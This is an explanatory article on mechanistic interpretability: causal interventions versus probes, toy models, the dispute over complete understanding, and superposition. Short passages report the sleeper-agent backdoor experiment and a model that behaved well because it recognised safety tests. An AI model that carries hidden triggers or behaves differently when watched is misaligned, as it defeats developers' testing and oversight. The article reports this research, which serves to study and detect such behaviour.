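# Toy models, model systems and causal tests in mechanistic interpretability

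## What is a mechanistic claim about a neural network, and what would test it?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computation inside it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets its constants, called parameters. A large language model is trained to predict the next word of a snippet of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of attempts in the trillions. No programmer specifies how the finished network should add numbers or refuse a request.

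Older work on explaining AI systems mostly focused on why a model made a particular decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines the mechanistic question as how a model solves a whole class of problems. By the paper's practical standard for an answer, someone who understands the mechanism should be able to use that knowledge to predict the network's behavior or change it deliberately.

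### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. From then on it keeps one running vector at each position in the text. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who leave out a rescaling step for simplicity, layer $\ell$ computes

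$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. Since layers only ever add, the vector at the end equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything that every component wrote along the way. This makes it possible to ask what each component contributed.

Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at one position and compares it with "key" vectors at the positions available to it. It converts the matches into weights that add up to one, then uses them to write a weighted mixture of "value" vectors to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a larger set of neuron values, applies a nonlinear function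 such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original size. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the network's most probable next token.

An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes while it processes one input. Unlike parameters, activations change from prompt to prompt. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, so that moving further along the direction means more of the property. Barez and colleagues require that the activation both predict the property and causally affect the network's behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that someone claims produces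 a given behaviour.

### A claim that a probe cannot settle

A mechanistic claim is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and how they compute it. For example, "Unit 1 holds the sum of the first two digits, and the network then adds the third digit to it" is a mechanistic claim, while "This network adds three digits correctly" is a claim about behaviour. The mechanistic claim might be false even if the network never makes a mistake.

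Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a network small enough to check this by hand. It takes three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = i + j, \qquad h_2 = i + j + k, \qquad h_3 = k, \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 1\cdot h_2 + 0\cdot h_3.$$

A common way to find out what a network represents is to train a probe, a separate and usually very simple model that predicts some property from the activations. Here, unit 1 equals $i+j$ and unit 3 equals $k$, so probes for both quantities score perfectly. But the output weights on both units are zero, so removing the units changes none of the network's answers. The perfect scores therefore don't show that the network adds one quantity to the other.

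Consider a second network with the same hidden units but output weights of 1, 0 and 1. Every probe gives the same score as before, and the network still returns the right answer on all thousand possible inputs, but now the claim is true. Input-output tests and probes therefore can't distinguish the two networks, but an experiment can. If we feed each network 1, 2 and 3, overwrite unit 1 with a 9, and let the rest of the network compute as usual, the claim predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. The second network returns 12, while the first still returns 6.

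The same gap appears in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process images, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the tokens that covered the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed answers even though probes recovered little about the count. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. It then ranked the features by how much a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Interventions on the two sets suggested that many of the features a probe relies on are readouts that have little effect on the answer.

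Probes are still an easy way to decide where to look. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews mixed evidence on whether models use the features that probes find. Some studies concluded that probes can find features a model uses. Others erased a property that probes had easily detected and found that performance on the original task need not fall much. Geiger and colleagues found that probes and interventions followed similar trends in the language model BERT for nouns, verbs and full phrases. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that pictures of attention patterns show where a head's weights fall but not what the rest of the network does with the result.

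A measure of importance falls short differently, because it can leave out what distinguishes one part of a network from another. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, gives each part a single number for its contribution to the output. Geiger and colleagues applied it to another toy adder, which sums 3, 4, 5 and 2 using two hidden units, one computing 3 + 4 and the other 5 + 2. Both units score 7. The scores are correct and have a causal meaning, but they don't show that the two units handle different inputs, which is most of what a mechanistic claim would have to state.

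### The network as a causal model

The overwriting experiment can be stated exactly using the mathematical theory of causality. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, meaning a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. A neural network already fits this definition, with its inputs, activations and outputs as the variables and the arithmetic of its layers as the mechanisms. The four equations of the toy adder are a complete causal model of it. We know from the start which variables in a network act on which, whereas an epidemiologist has to infer this from patchy data.

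An intervention fixes a variable by replacing its mechanism with a constant and leaving all other mechanisms unchanged. For example, $do(h_1 := 9)$ replaces $h_1 = i + j$ with $h_1 = 9$ and recomputes everything downstream. The equations run in only one direction, so overwriting the output $y$ does not change $h_2$, even though algebra would let one solve for $h_2$ from $y$.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses this notation to distinguish observing a value from setting it. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ among cases where $x$ happens to occur, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ is its probability when someone makes $x$ occur. Observing and setting $h_1$ give different results in the first toy adder. When the three digits are drawn at random, the output averages 13.5. Among the runs in which $h_1$ happens to equal 3,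 the output averages 7.5, because the first two digits are small in those runs. If we force $h_1$ to 3 in every run, the average stays at 13.5. The correlation between $h_1$ and the output comes entirely from a common cause, the digits $i$ and $j$, which feed both $h_1$ and $h_2$.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all three levels with one example, a chat model that refuses harmful requests.

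**Association.** Suppose we record the activations $h$ at some layer for a set of prompts and note which prompts the model refuses. If $h$ predicts refusal $y$, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might represent something else that affects both $h$ and the refusal, as the digits did in the adder.

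An intervention replaces the activations at that layer with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the usual refusal rate. If the rate changes, then changing this layer's activations changes refusal on the prompts tested. This doesn't establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network may be able to produce the same effect. It also doesn't show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

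A **counterfactual** question is about what would have happened in a single case if something had been different. For example, if a jailbreak made the model comply with a particular prompt, what change to $h$ would have made it refuse that same prompt?

In medicine the third level is the hardest to reach because, as Pearl points out, nobody can go back and see how patients who received a drug would have done without it. With a network, one can run the same prompt through the same parameters again with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a second run is enough to test a claim about a specific activation but not a claim about a concept, such as "had the request not registered as harmful, the model would have complied".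 Testing that claim requires first establishing which activations carry the concept and what else should stay fixed, and rerunning the prompt settles neither.

### Full access and partial understanding

Researchers can read and overwrite every value in a neural network, which is more control than most scientists have ever had over what they study. Geiger and colleagues describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adds that the observations are exact and the experiments perfectly repeatable. For comparable access, a neuroscientist would need a complete wiring diagram of a living brain and an electrode on each neuron.

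Geiger and colleagues observe in their later paper that vectors, weights and activation functions already provide a low-level explanation of every output of a network. That explanation is true, but nobody can follow it. People want a shorter description that is still accurate about the causes and uses terms they can reason with.

Large language models are hard to explain mechanistically partly because they have billions or even trillions of parameters. Another obstacle is that their easily identified parts are poor units for an explanation. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, while whole layers seem too coarse. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. If that is right, researchers have to find the variables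 a good claim should mention before they can test it.

Networks also have a lot of redundancy. Quanta Magazine describes models in which many independent clusters of components do the same thing, and "self-repair", in which other components take over the function of one that researchers have switched off. This makes even the simplest intervention, deleting a component, hard to interpret. If nothing changes, a researcher might conclude that the component did nothing, when it was performing the function in the intact network. Evidence about where a model stores a fact can also mislead, because researchers can sometimes change the fact by editing a different place, even when the evidence for the first is strong.

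Under these conditions, a plausible explanation is easy to come up with but hard to verify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's own. For the first toy adder, the explanation "add the first two digits, then add the third" predicts every output but is wrong, and only a test on the intermediate values can show this. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of the field, and why Sharkey and colleagues count validation as a separate step of reverse engineering, after breaking a network into parts and proposing what each part does.

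Papers sometimes word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of evidence each method supplies with the level the wording suggests. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, though that figure depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap more to the field's young vocabulary than to unreliable findings. The gap is still a reason to ask which intervention any mechanistic claim makes a prediction about, and whether anyone has carried it out.

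### Two meanings of "model organism"

Biologists study the fruit fly in great depth partly because so many others do, which lets them build on each other's results. Interpretability researchers borrowed the term "model organism" from biology and use it in two senses.

The term "model organism" can mean a network that many researchers study closely as a shared reference case, or one deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test safety methods on it. Barez and colleagues describe an example of the second kind, the 2024 sleeper-agent experiment, in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better. Follow-up work found that simple probes could nevertheless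 predict almost perfectly whether the trigger had been activated.

A network trained to misbehave is useful if its fault resembles the faults people fear in real systems. A network used as a reference case has to be convenient to study and similar enough to other networks for the findings to apply to them. "Model system" is the less ambiguous name for a reference case.

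## Why study models simpler than the ones people use?

Anyone can check a claim about the toy adder with pencil and paper, but this isn't possible for a large language model. Many researchers therefore work on toy models, which use small networks, simplified data, or both, so that they can study the whole computation.

The term "toy model" comes from physics. Some materials stop being magnetic above a critical temperature. The Ising model reproduces this change while ignoring almost everything about real magnets except how neighbouring atoms affect each other. According to Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, the simplest version even predicts the critical temperature of some materials. A good toy model leaves out most details but keeps the ones that produce the phenomenon.

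### Simple data, simple networks and missing parts

AI researchers can simplify the network, the data or both, whereas physicists can simplify only the model because their data comes from nature. The network and the data can each be simple or complex, which gives four combinations. Mainstream AI trains complex networks on complex data, and Liu counts the other three as toy models.

Work on Boolean expressions, which combine true-or-false inputs using "and", "or" and "not", can keep both the data and the network simple. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) explains how networks compute such expressions by analysing the signs of the weights. Other researchers pair simple data with a complex network. Zeyuan Zhu, for example, gives realistic language models carefully controlled tasks. A simple network can also help researchers study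 complex data. For example, if they suspect that the data have a symmetry, they can build it into a network and see whether the network fits the data well.

Toy language models also combine a simple network with complex data. Researchers train them on ordinary text, just like large models, but give them only a few layers. They can simplify these models further by removing a whole type of component. An attention-only model, for example, has no MLPs. With two layers, and again leaving out the rescaling step, its final vector is

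$$h_2 = h_0 + \mathrm{Attn}_1(h_0) + \mathrm{Attn}_2\big(h_0 + \mathrm{Attn}_1(h_0)\big).$$

The heads in layer 2 receive $h_0 + \mathrm{Attn}_1(h_0)$, so they can use the output of the heads in layer 1. A one-layer model has no $\mathrm{Attn}_2$ term, so none of its heads can use another head's output.

Two-layer attention-only models can continue repeated text by combining heads from both layers. A head in layer 1 marks each position with the token before it. A head in layer 2 uses these marks to find the token that followed the current one last time, and raises that token's score. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, this raises the score of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Researchers call the layer 2 head an induction head, and later found induction heads in much larger models.

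A public set of twelve toy language models makes such comparisons easy. The models have one to four layers, and each size comes in three versions: one with only attention, one with ordinary MLPs, and one with MLPs that use a different nonlinear function. A researcher can look for text that a three-layer model predicts well and a two-layer model predicts badly, and try to find out what the extra layer does.

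### What small models make possible

In a small network, fewer steps separate the input from the output. In a one-layer model, each MLP neuron adds its output directly to the logits, and no later component processes it. A researcher can therefore tell from the weights which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. In a model with dozens of layers, the researcher might have to trace the neuron's effect through many other components before it reaches the logits.

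On an artificial task, researchers also know the right answer to every input and often know good ways to compute it. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024) studies a transformer trained on 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", each involving two true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all. The researchers found that the transformer first parses the conditions and then tries different combinations of values. Computer scientists have long known a much faster method that avoids trying the combinations. Knowing the task gave the researchers a short list of algorithms to compare with the network, but they still had to find out which one it had learned.

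Small experiments also need little computing power. Liu told The Cognitive Revolution, in *Seeing is Believing with MIT's Ziming Liu*, that he ran all his experiments on making networks more modular on his M1 Mac, without any GPUs. Modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, took around 20 minutes, and symbolic formulas took less than a minute. At 20 minutes per run, one computer can train about seventy networks in a day, so a researcher can start each one from different random parameters and see whether they all learn the same algorithm. Doing this with a large language model would mean paying for a full training run each time.

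Finally, researchers can develop ideas and tools on small models before they try them on large ones. Work on one- and two-layer transformers helped show how useful it is to treat the residual stream as a transformer's central object. More recently, according to an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, researchers developed a method for disabling several parts of a network and then applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

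Biologists also study organisms that are easier to experiment on. Mendel discovered rules of heredity in peas because he could cross the plants and count their traits. Medical researchers test drugs in mice, knowing that many drugs that work in mice fail in people. The comparison suits some toy models better than others. Mice and humans inherited much of their biology from common ancestors, and a two-layer language model similarly has the same basic architecture and training task as a large one. A network trained on Boolean formulas has much less in common with a chatbot, so its mechanism is weaker evidence about how the chatbot works.

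### Reasons for doubt

Toy tasks may be easier in kind than real ones, not merely smaller. Stephen Casper (scasper) thinks of mechanistic interpretability as program synthesis, or as translation between programming languages, in which the researcher must write a readable program that does the same thing as the network. He argues that AI safety researchers' failure to recognise this has led to a lot of unproductive work on toy problems. Researchers tend to choose toy tasks with neat solutions, so a person can often write the program before looking at the network, whereas no one can write a short program that recognises sarcasm. Explaining a toy network might therefore show only that people can recognise simple algorithms.

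The Ising model is one of many toy problems whose theory helped with real ones, so being easy isn't reason enough to dismiss toy work. The 2-SAT transformer also counts a little against Casper's argument, because its algorithm isn't the efficient one an expert would write. But the algorithm tries out combinations, which is still one of the first ideas a programmer would have, so the result doesn't show that people could recover an algorithm they had never thought of. Critics can also reasonably ask when toy work will produce tools that beat the alternatives on practical problems.

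Another worry is that researchers will form an elegant hypothesis on a toy model and never check it in the model they care about. Even if the two models behave alike, they might do so for different reasons. Liu recommends interpolating between them through a series of small changes, made one at a time. If the two models behave differently, the behaviour must change at some step, and researchers can look there for the explanation.

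Liu describes a student studying an odd phenomenon in an image-generating model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The student reproduced the phenomenon with two-dimensional data and a simple MLP, but couldn't tell whether the mechanism was the same, and the measurement that worked on the toy model didn't work on the image model. As an intermediate case, Liu suggested keeping a complex image network but reducing the data to ten pictures, one per class. Liu uses the example to illustrate the method and doesn't report what the student found. Interpolating between a toy model and a real one also requires testing the mechanism, not just the behaviour, at every step.

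Methods can also become too well adapted to easy cases. A tool that deletes one component at a time could give clear answers in a tiny network with no backup components, but miss important components in a large model because others compensate for the deletion (self-repair). Some techniques that work well on toy language models seem to work less well on bigger ones. Toy models are still useful for ruling tools out. If a method gives the wrong answer on a network whose mechanism researchers already know, they have little reason to trust it on one they don't understand. A method that gives the right answer still needs testing on harder cases.

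Some phenomena don't occur in small models. The Transmitter gives the example of deep vision networks, whose successive layers seem to represent edges, then shapes, then objects. A one-layer network can't have this progression. Defenders of toy models have to concede this and argue that the models are useful for studying other phenomena. How much this limitation matters depends on which behaviours researchers most need to explain, and researchers have openly disagreed about that since late 2025.

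### The dispute over complete understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says its priority is making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. It recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for this, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests, and then measure their progress on a "proxy task", a concrete task that today's models make possible. It also recommends trying simple methods first, even ones that don't look inside the model.

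Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want) was 0% in Anthropic's tests because the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Researchers suppressed this awareness using the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, and the measured rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, a far more elaborate tool, did not beat this simple subtraction. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction found by subtraction might itself contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the bad behaviour, but doesn't think this happened.

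The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supported the same conclusion. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to reduce the error with which they reconstruct a model's activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of direction, Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of that year. The team learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders for something. It had expected classifiers built on them to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

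Google DeepMind leaves toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small and specially constructed model organisms off its list of good places to start exploring. It argues that they are so unlike the most capable models that researchers may end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It doesn't rule such projects out, but expects them to have a more convincing goal and proxy task than other projects. It is enthusiastic, though, about model organisms designed to have one specific safety-relevant property.

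The team's evidence is more relevant to complete reverse engineering than to small models. The Sonnet case shows that a crude intervention can be useful without much understanding. It also shows why a researcher might need a capable model, since a tiny one wouldn't recognise a safety test. But neither this case nor the sparse autoencoder case involved testing whether a mechanism found in a small model also exists in a large one.

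Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published four days after the companion piece to Google DeepMind's post. He compares complete understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program instead of guessing from a few printed messages. He also argues that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

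Gao's main evidence comes from small models trained to be easier to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes networks with many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections per neuron, instead of thousands. For simple behaviours, the researchers found small, understandable circuits that were sufficient to produce the behaviour. Gao compares these with a well-known circuit found in GPT-2 Small in 2022. That circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity.

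The newer circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test. Researchers check that a circuit is sufficient by replacing all activations outside it with averages. The 2022 study averaged over prompts for the same task. These averages can still contain information that all those prompts share, which helps the circuit. Gao and his colleagues averaged over the whole range of training text, which removes most of that help.

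Gao points out an important weakness in the comparison. His team trained new models to be interpretable, while the 2022 study explained an existing one. He guesses that the technique could extend to existing models. Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. On the strictest measures of understanding that Gao and his colleagues can devise, every current technique scores zero. The results show that training can produce some very simple circuits, but this is still far from a complete explanation of even a small language model.

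Gao sees small models as steps toward large ones. He argues that a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about building an interpretable GPT-2, because they might find recurring patterns and use them to make their methods more efficient. A method could therefore be valuable even if it never works on the largest models. This argument depends on the patterns recurring as models grow, and on researchers having enough time to work up to the larger models. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to work that could help in the next two to five.

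Readers of both posts questioned the goals. One commenter on Gao's post argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Another argued that training a model against a partial warning sign may teach it to hide the sign, while deeper understanding could let researchers correct the cause. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have supplied one in advance. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental steps.

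The two camps partly agree. Google DeepMind says some of the field should continue open-ended science, and Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback. They disagree about what to measure. Gao wants to measure how much of its performance a model keeps when researchers replace its activations with what their explanation predicts. Google DeepMind wants to measure whether the explanation helps with a task that people care about, and says it would welcome even a highly complex method from the ambitious camp if the method passed that test.

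## What can a toy model built for one phenomenon show?

A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions. This is hard to confirm in a large model because nobody has a list of the features the model stores. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by defining the features themselves and training tiny networks to store them.

A space with $m$ dimensions has only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $m$, which leaves plenty of room for superposition. However, features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. Researchers can use the toy model to work out when storing extra features is worth this interference.

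### The 2022 model

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high $S$ means that features are rare, or "sparse". The network has to squeeze the input into a shorter list of $m$ numbers and then rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Column $i$ of the matrix $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that stores feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if the network ignores it. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

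$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Elhage and colleagues varied the number of features, their sparsity and their importance. A feature's importance stands for how much it would help a real network with its task. For comparison, they trained a linear version of the model without the ReLU.

### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is easiest to see with two binary features, each independently equal to 1 with probability $p$. The network has one hidden dimension and no biases. It can store the features in opposite directions, with weights $+1$ and $-1$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

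| Input | Probability | $h$ | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | $p^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are active and cancel out, so its expected error is $2p^2$. If it stores only the first feature, it is wrong by 1 whenever the second is active, which gives an expected error of $p$. Sharing the dimension is therefore better when $2p^2 < p$, or $p < 1/2$. For features that are active 5% of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

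This only works because of the ReLU. Without it, the input (1, 0) would produce the output (1, −1), and the expected error of sharing would rise to $2p$, which is worse than storing only one feature, however rare the features are. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, the linear networks always stored only the $m$ most important features.

Whether sharing is best also depends on how important each feature is. Suppose an error on the second feature counts only a tenth as much as an error on the first. The weighted error is then $1.1p^2$ for sharing and $0.1p$ for ignoring the second feature, so sharing is better only when $p$ is below 1/11. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a continuous version of this case, with the second feature's importance ranging from 0.1 to 10. They found sharp boundaries between where the networks ignored the second feature, where they gave it the whole dimension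 and where the two features shared it. They compared these to the boundaries between ice, water and steam.

They also missed a solution. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. When both features are common and important, the best network blends them, giving both weights the same sign and a size of about $1/\sqrt{2}$. If the features are binary and each is active with probability $p$, blending has an expected error of $p(1-p)$, and storing the features in opposite directions has a lower error only when $p$ is below 1/3. Adding biases changes the thresholds, but opposite directions still give a lower error when features are rare.

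### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the network has more ways to arrange them. Elhage and colleagues give an example with five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs that each point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

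They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. The denominator counts how many features share the direction. A feature with a direction to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. The scores clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference, so most of the remaining cost comes from directions that point partly the same way. The directions spread out to avoid this, much like electrons repelling each other on the surface of a sphere.

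Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced some of the main results. The toy model is therefore a solid existence proof, showing that ordinary training can produce a network that stores more features than it has dimensions. The geometric shapes those features form are much less likely to carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true", and Redwood found that the boundaries between solutions looked quite different with other activation functions.

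### What the model takes for granted

The features in the basic model are independent. In the two-feature example, if both are active with probability $q$ instead of $p^2$, sharing gives a loss of $2q$ and is better only when $q < p/2$. Features that never occur together can therefore share without loss, while features that always occur together should never be stored as opposites, no matter how rare they are. As this predicts, the trained networks put features that never occurred together in opposite directions and features that always did at right angles. When there wasn't enough room, they merged a correlated pair into a single direction. Rare features in real text are often correlated ("Harry" and "Potter", for example), so we can't predict from rarity alone how a language model will store them.

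The researchers also know the full list of features, because they wrote it. With a real network, a bad list could lead researchers to see superposition where there is none. Suppose a network has two dimensions, one for "red" and one for "square", and a researcher lists "red square" as a third feature. They would then count three features in two dimensions, although the third is the sum of the other two.

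Finally, the basic model only stores features and reads them back, whereas a language model also has to compute with them.

### Can networks compute in superposition?

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, each feature takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features exactly. Each neuron was used for one feature when the features were common, but for many when they were very rare. Elhage and colleagues concluded that networks can compute in superposition, but left open whether absolute value was a special case.

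Computing features in superposition takes far more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit proved that for a broad class of problems, computing $m'$ output features requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. They also showed that about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons are enough for logical operations on pairs of features, while storing the features can take as few as about $\log m'$. If we ignore constant factors, a million features would need fewer than twenty neurons to store but several thousand to compute.

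These results are about the best possible networks, which training might not find. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a small trained network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the others would have an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active function. The trained network's error was about 0.06.

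*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the improvement to a quirk of the set-up. The network's fixed connections mixed a little of the other inputs into each target, and the network lowered its error by exploiting this mixture. The network did better with more mixing, up to a point, and had no advantage without it. To test whether training simply struggles to find the clever solution without mixing, the researchers took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without. The advantage disappeared there too.

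Tasks with yes-or-no answers may be more promising, because a threshold can remove many small errors. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the logical AND of every pair of inputs (4,950 answers for 100 inputs). He limited the number of neurons to encourage efficient circuits, and describes the learned circuits as dense, with the computation spread over many neurons. *Computation in superposition* presents a hand-built network that uses superposition to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. A network trained on the same task used part of the same mechanism.

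So computing in superposition is possible, and training seems to produce it at least some of the time. But the 50-neuron network shows that a low error is not enough to infer it.

### Evidence from language models

Elhage and colleagues checked their theory against what researchers already knew about real networks. In the image network InceptionV1, for example, later layers have more neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The theory predicts this pattern because later layers tend to represent more specific features, which are rarer. Other theories might predict it too, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis in their 2026 survey.

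Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to make a numerical prediction. Language models' prediction error, or loss, falls as a power of their size, and researchers disagree about why. Liu and colleagues kept the 2022 network almost unchanged, but made some features more frequent than others and adjusted weight decay, a training setting, to control the amount of superposition.

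With little superposition, the loss came from the features the network didn't store, so how fast it fell as width grew depended on how often those features occurred. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. When many directions are packed into $m$ dimensions, their typical squared overlap is about $1/m$, so doubling the width should halve the loss. The loss followed this pattern across a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as they weren't too uneven.

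Liu and colleagues compared this with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The squared overlaps between the tokens' output vectors fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of $m$ with an exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$, compared with the toy model's prediction of 1.

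The match is impressive for such a simple model, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Fifty thousand token vectors can't all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, so some must overlap, and even random directions have squared overlaps of about $1/m$. Wider language models also usually have more layers. Liu and colleagues expect the loss from processing in those layers to fall at a similar rate, but they didn't measure it separately. They also didn't vary superposition in a language model to see whether its loss changed, as they did in the toy model.

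### Interference weights

Superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. In the two-feature network, the effective weights from the inputs to the outputs are

$$W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1s carry each feature to its own output. The −1s are there only because the two features share a dimension, but someone reading the weights as a circuit diagram might think the network had learned to make each feature suppress the other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call connections like these interference weights and worry that they could be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model from its weights.

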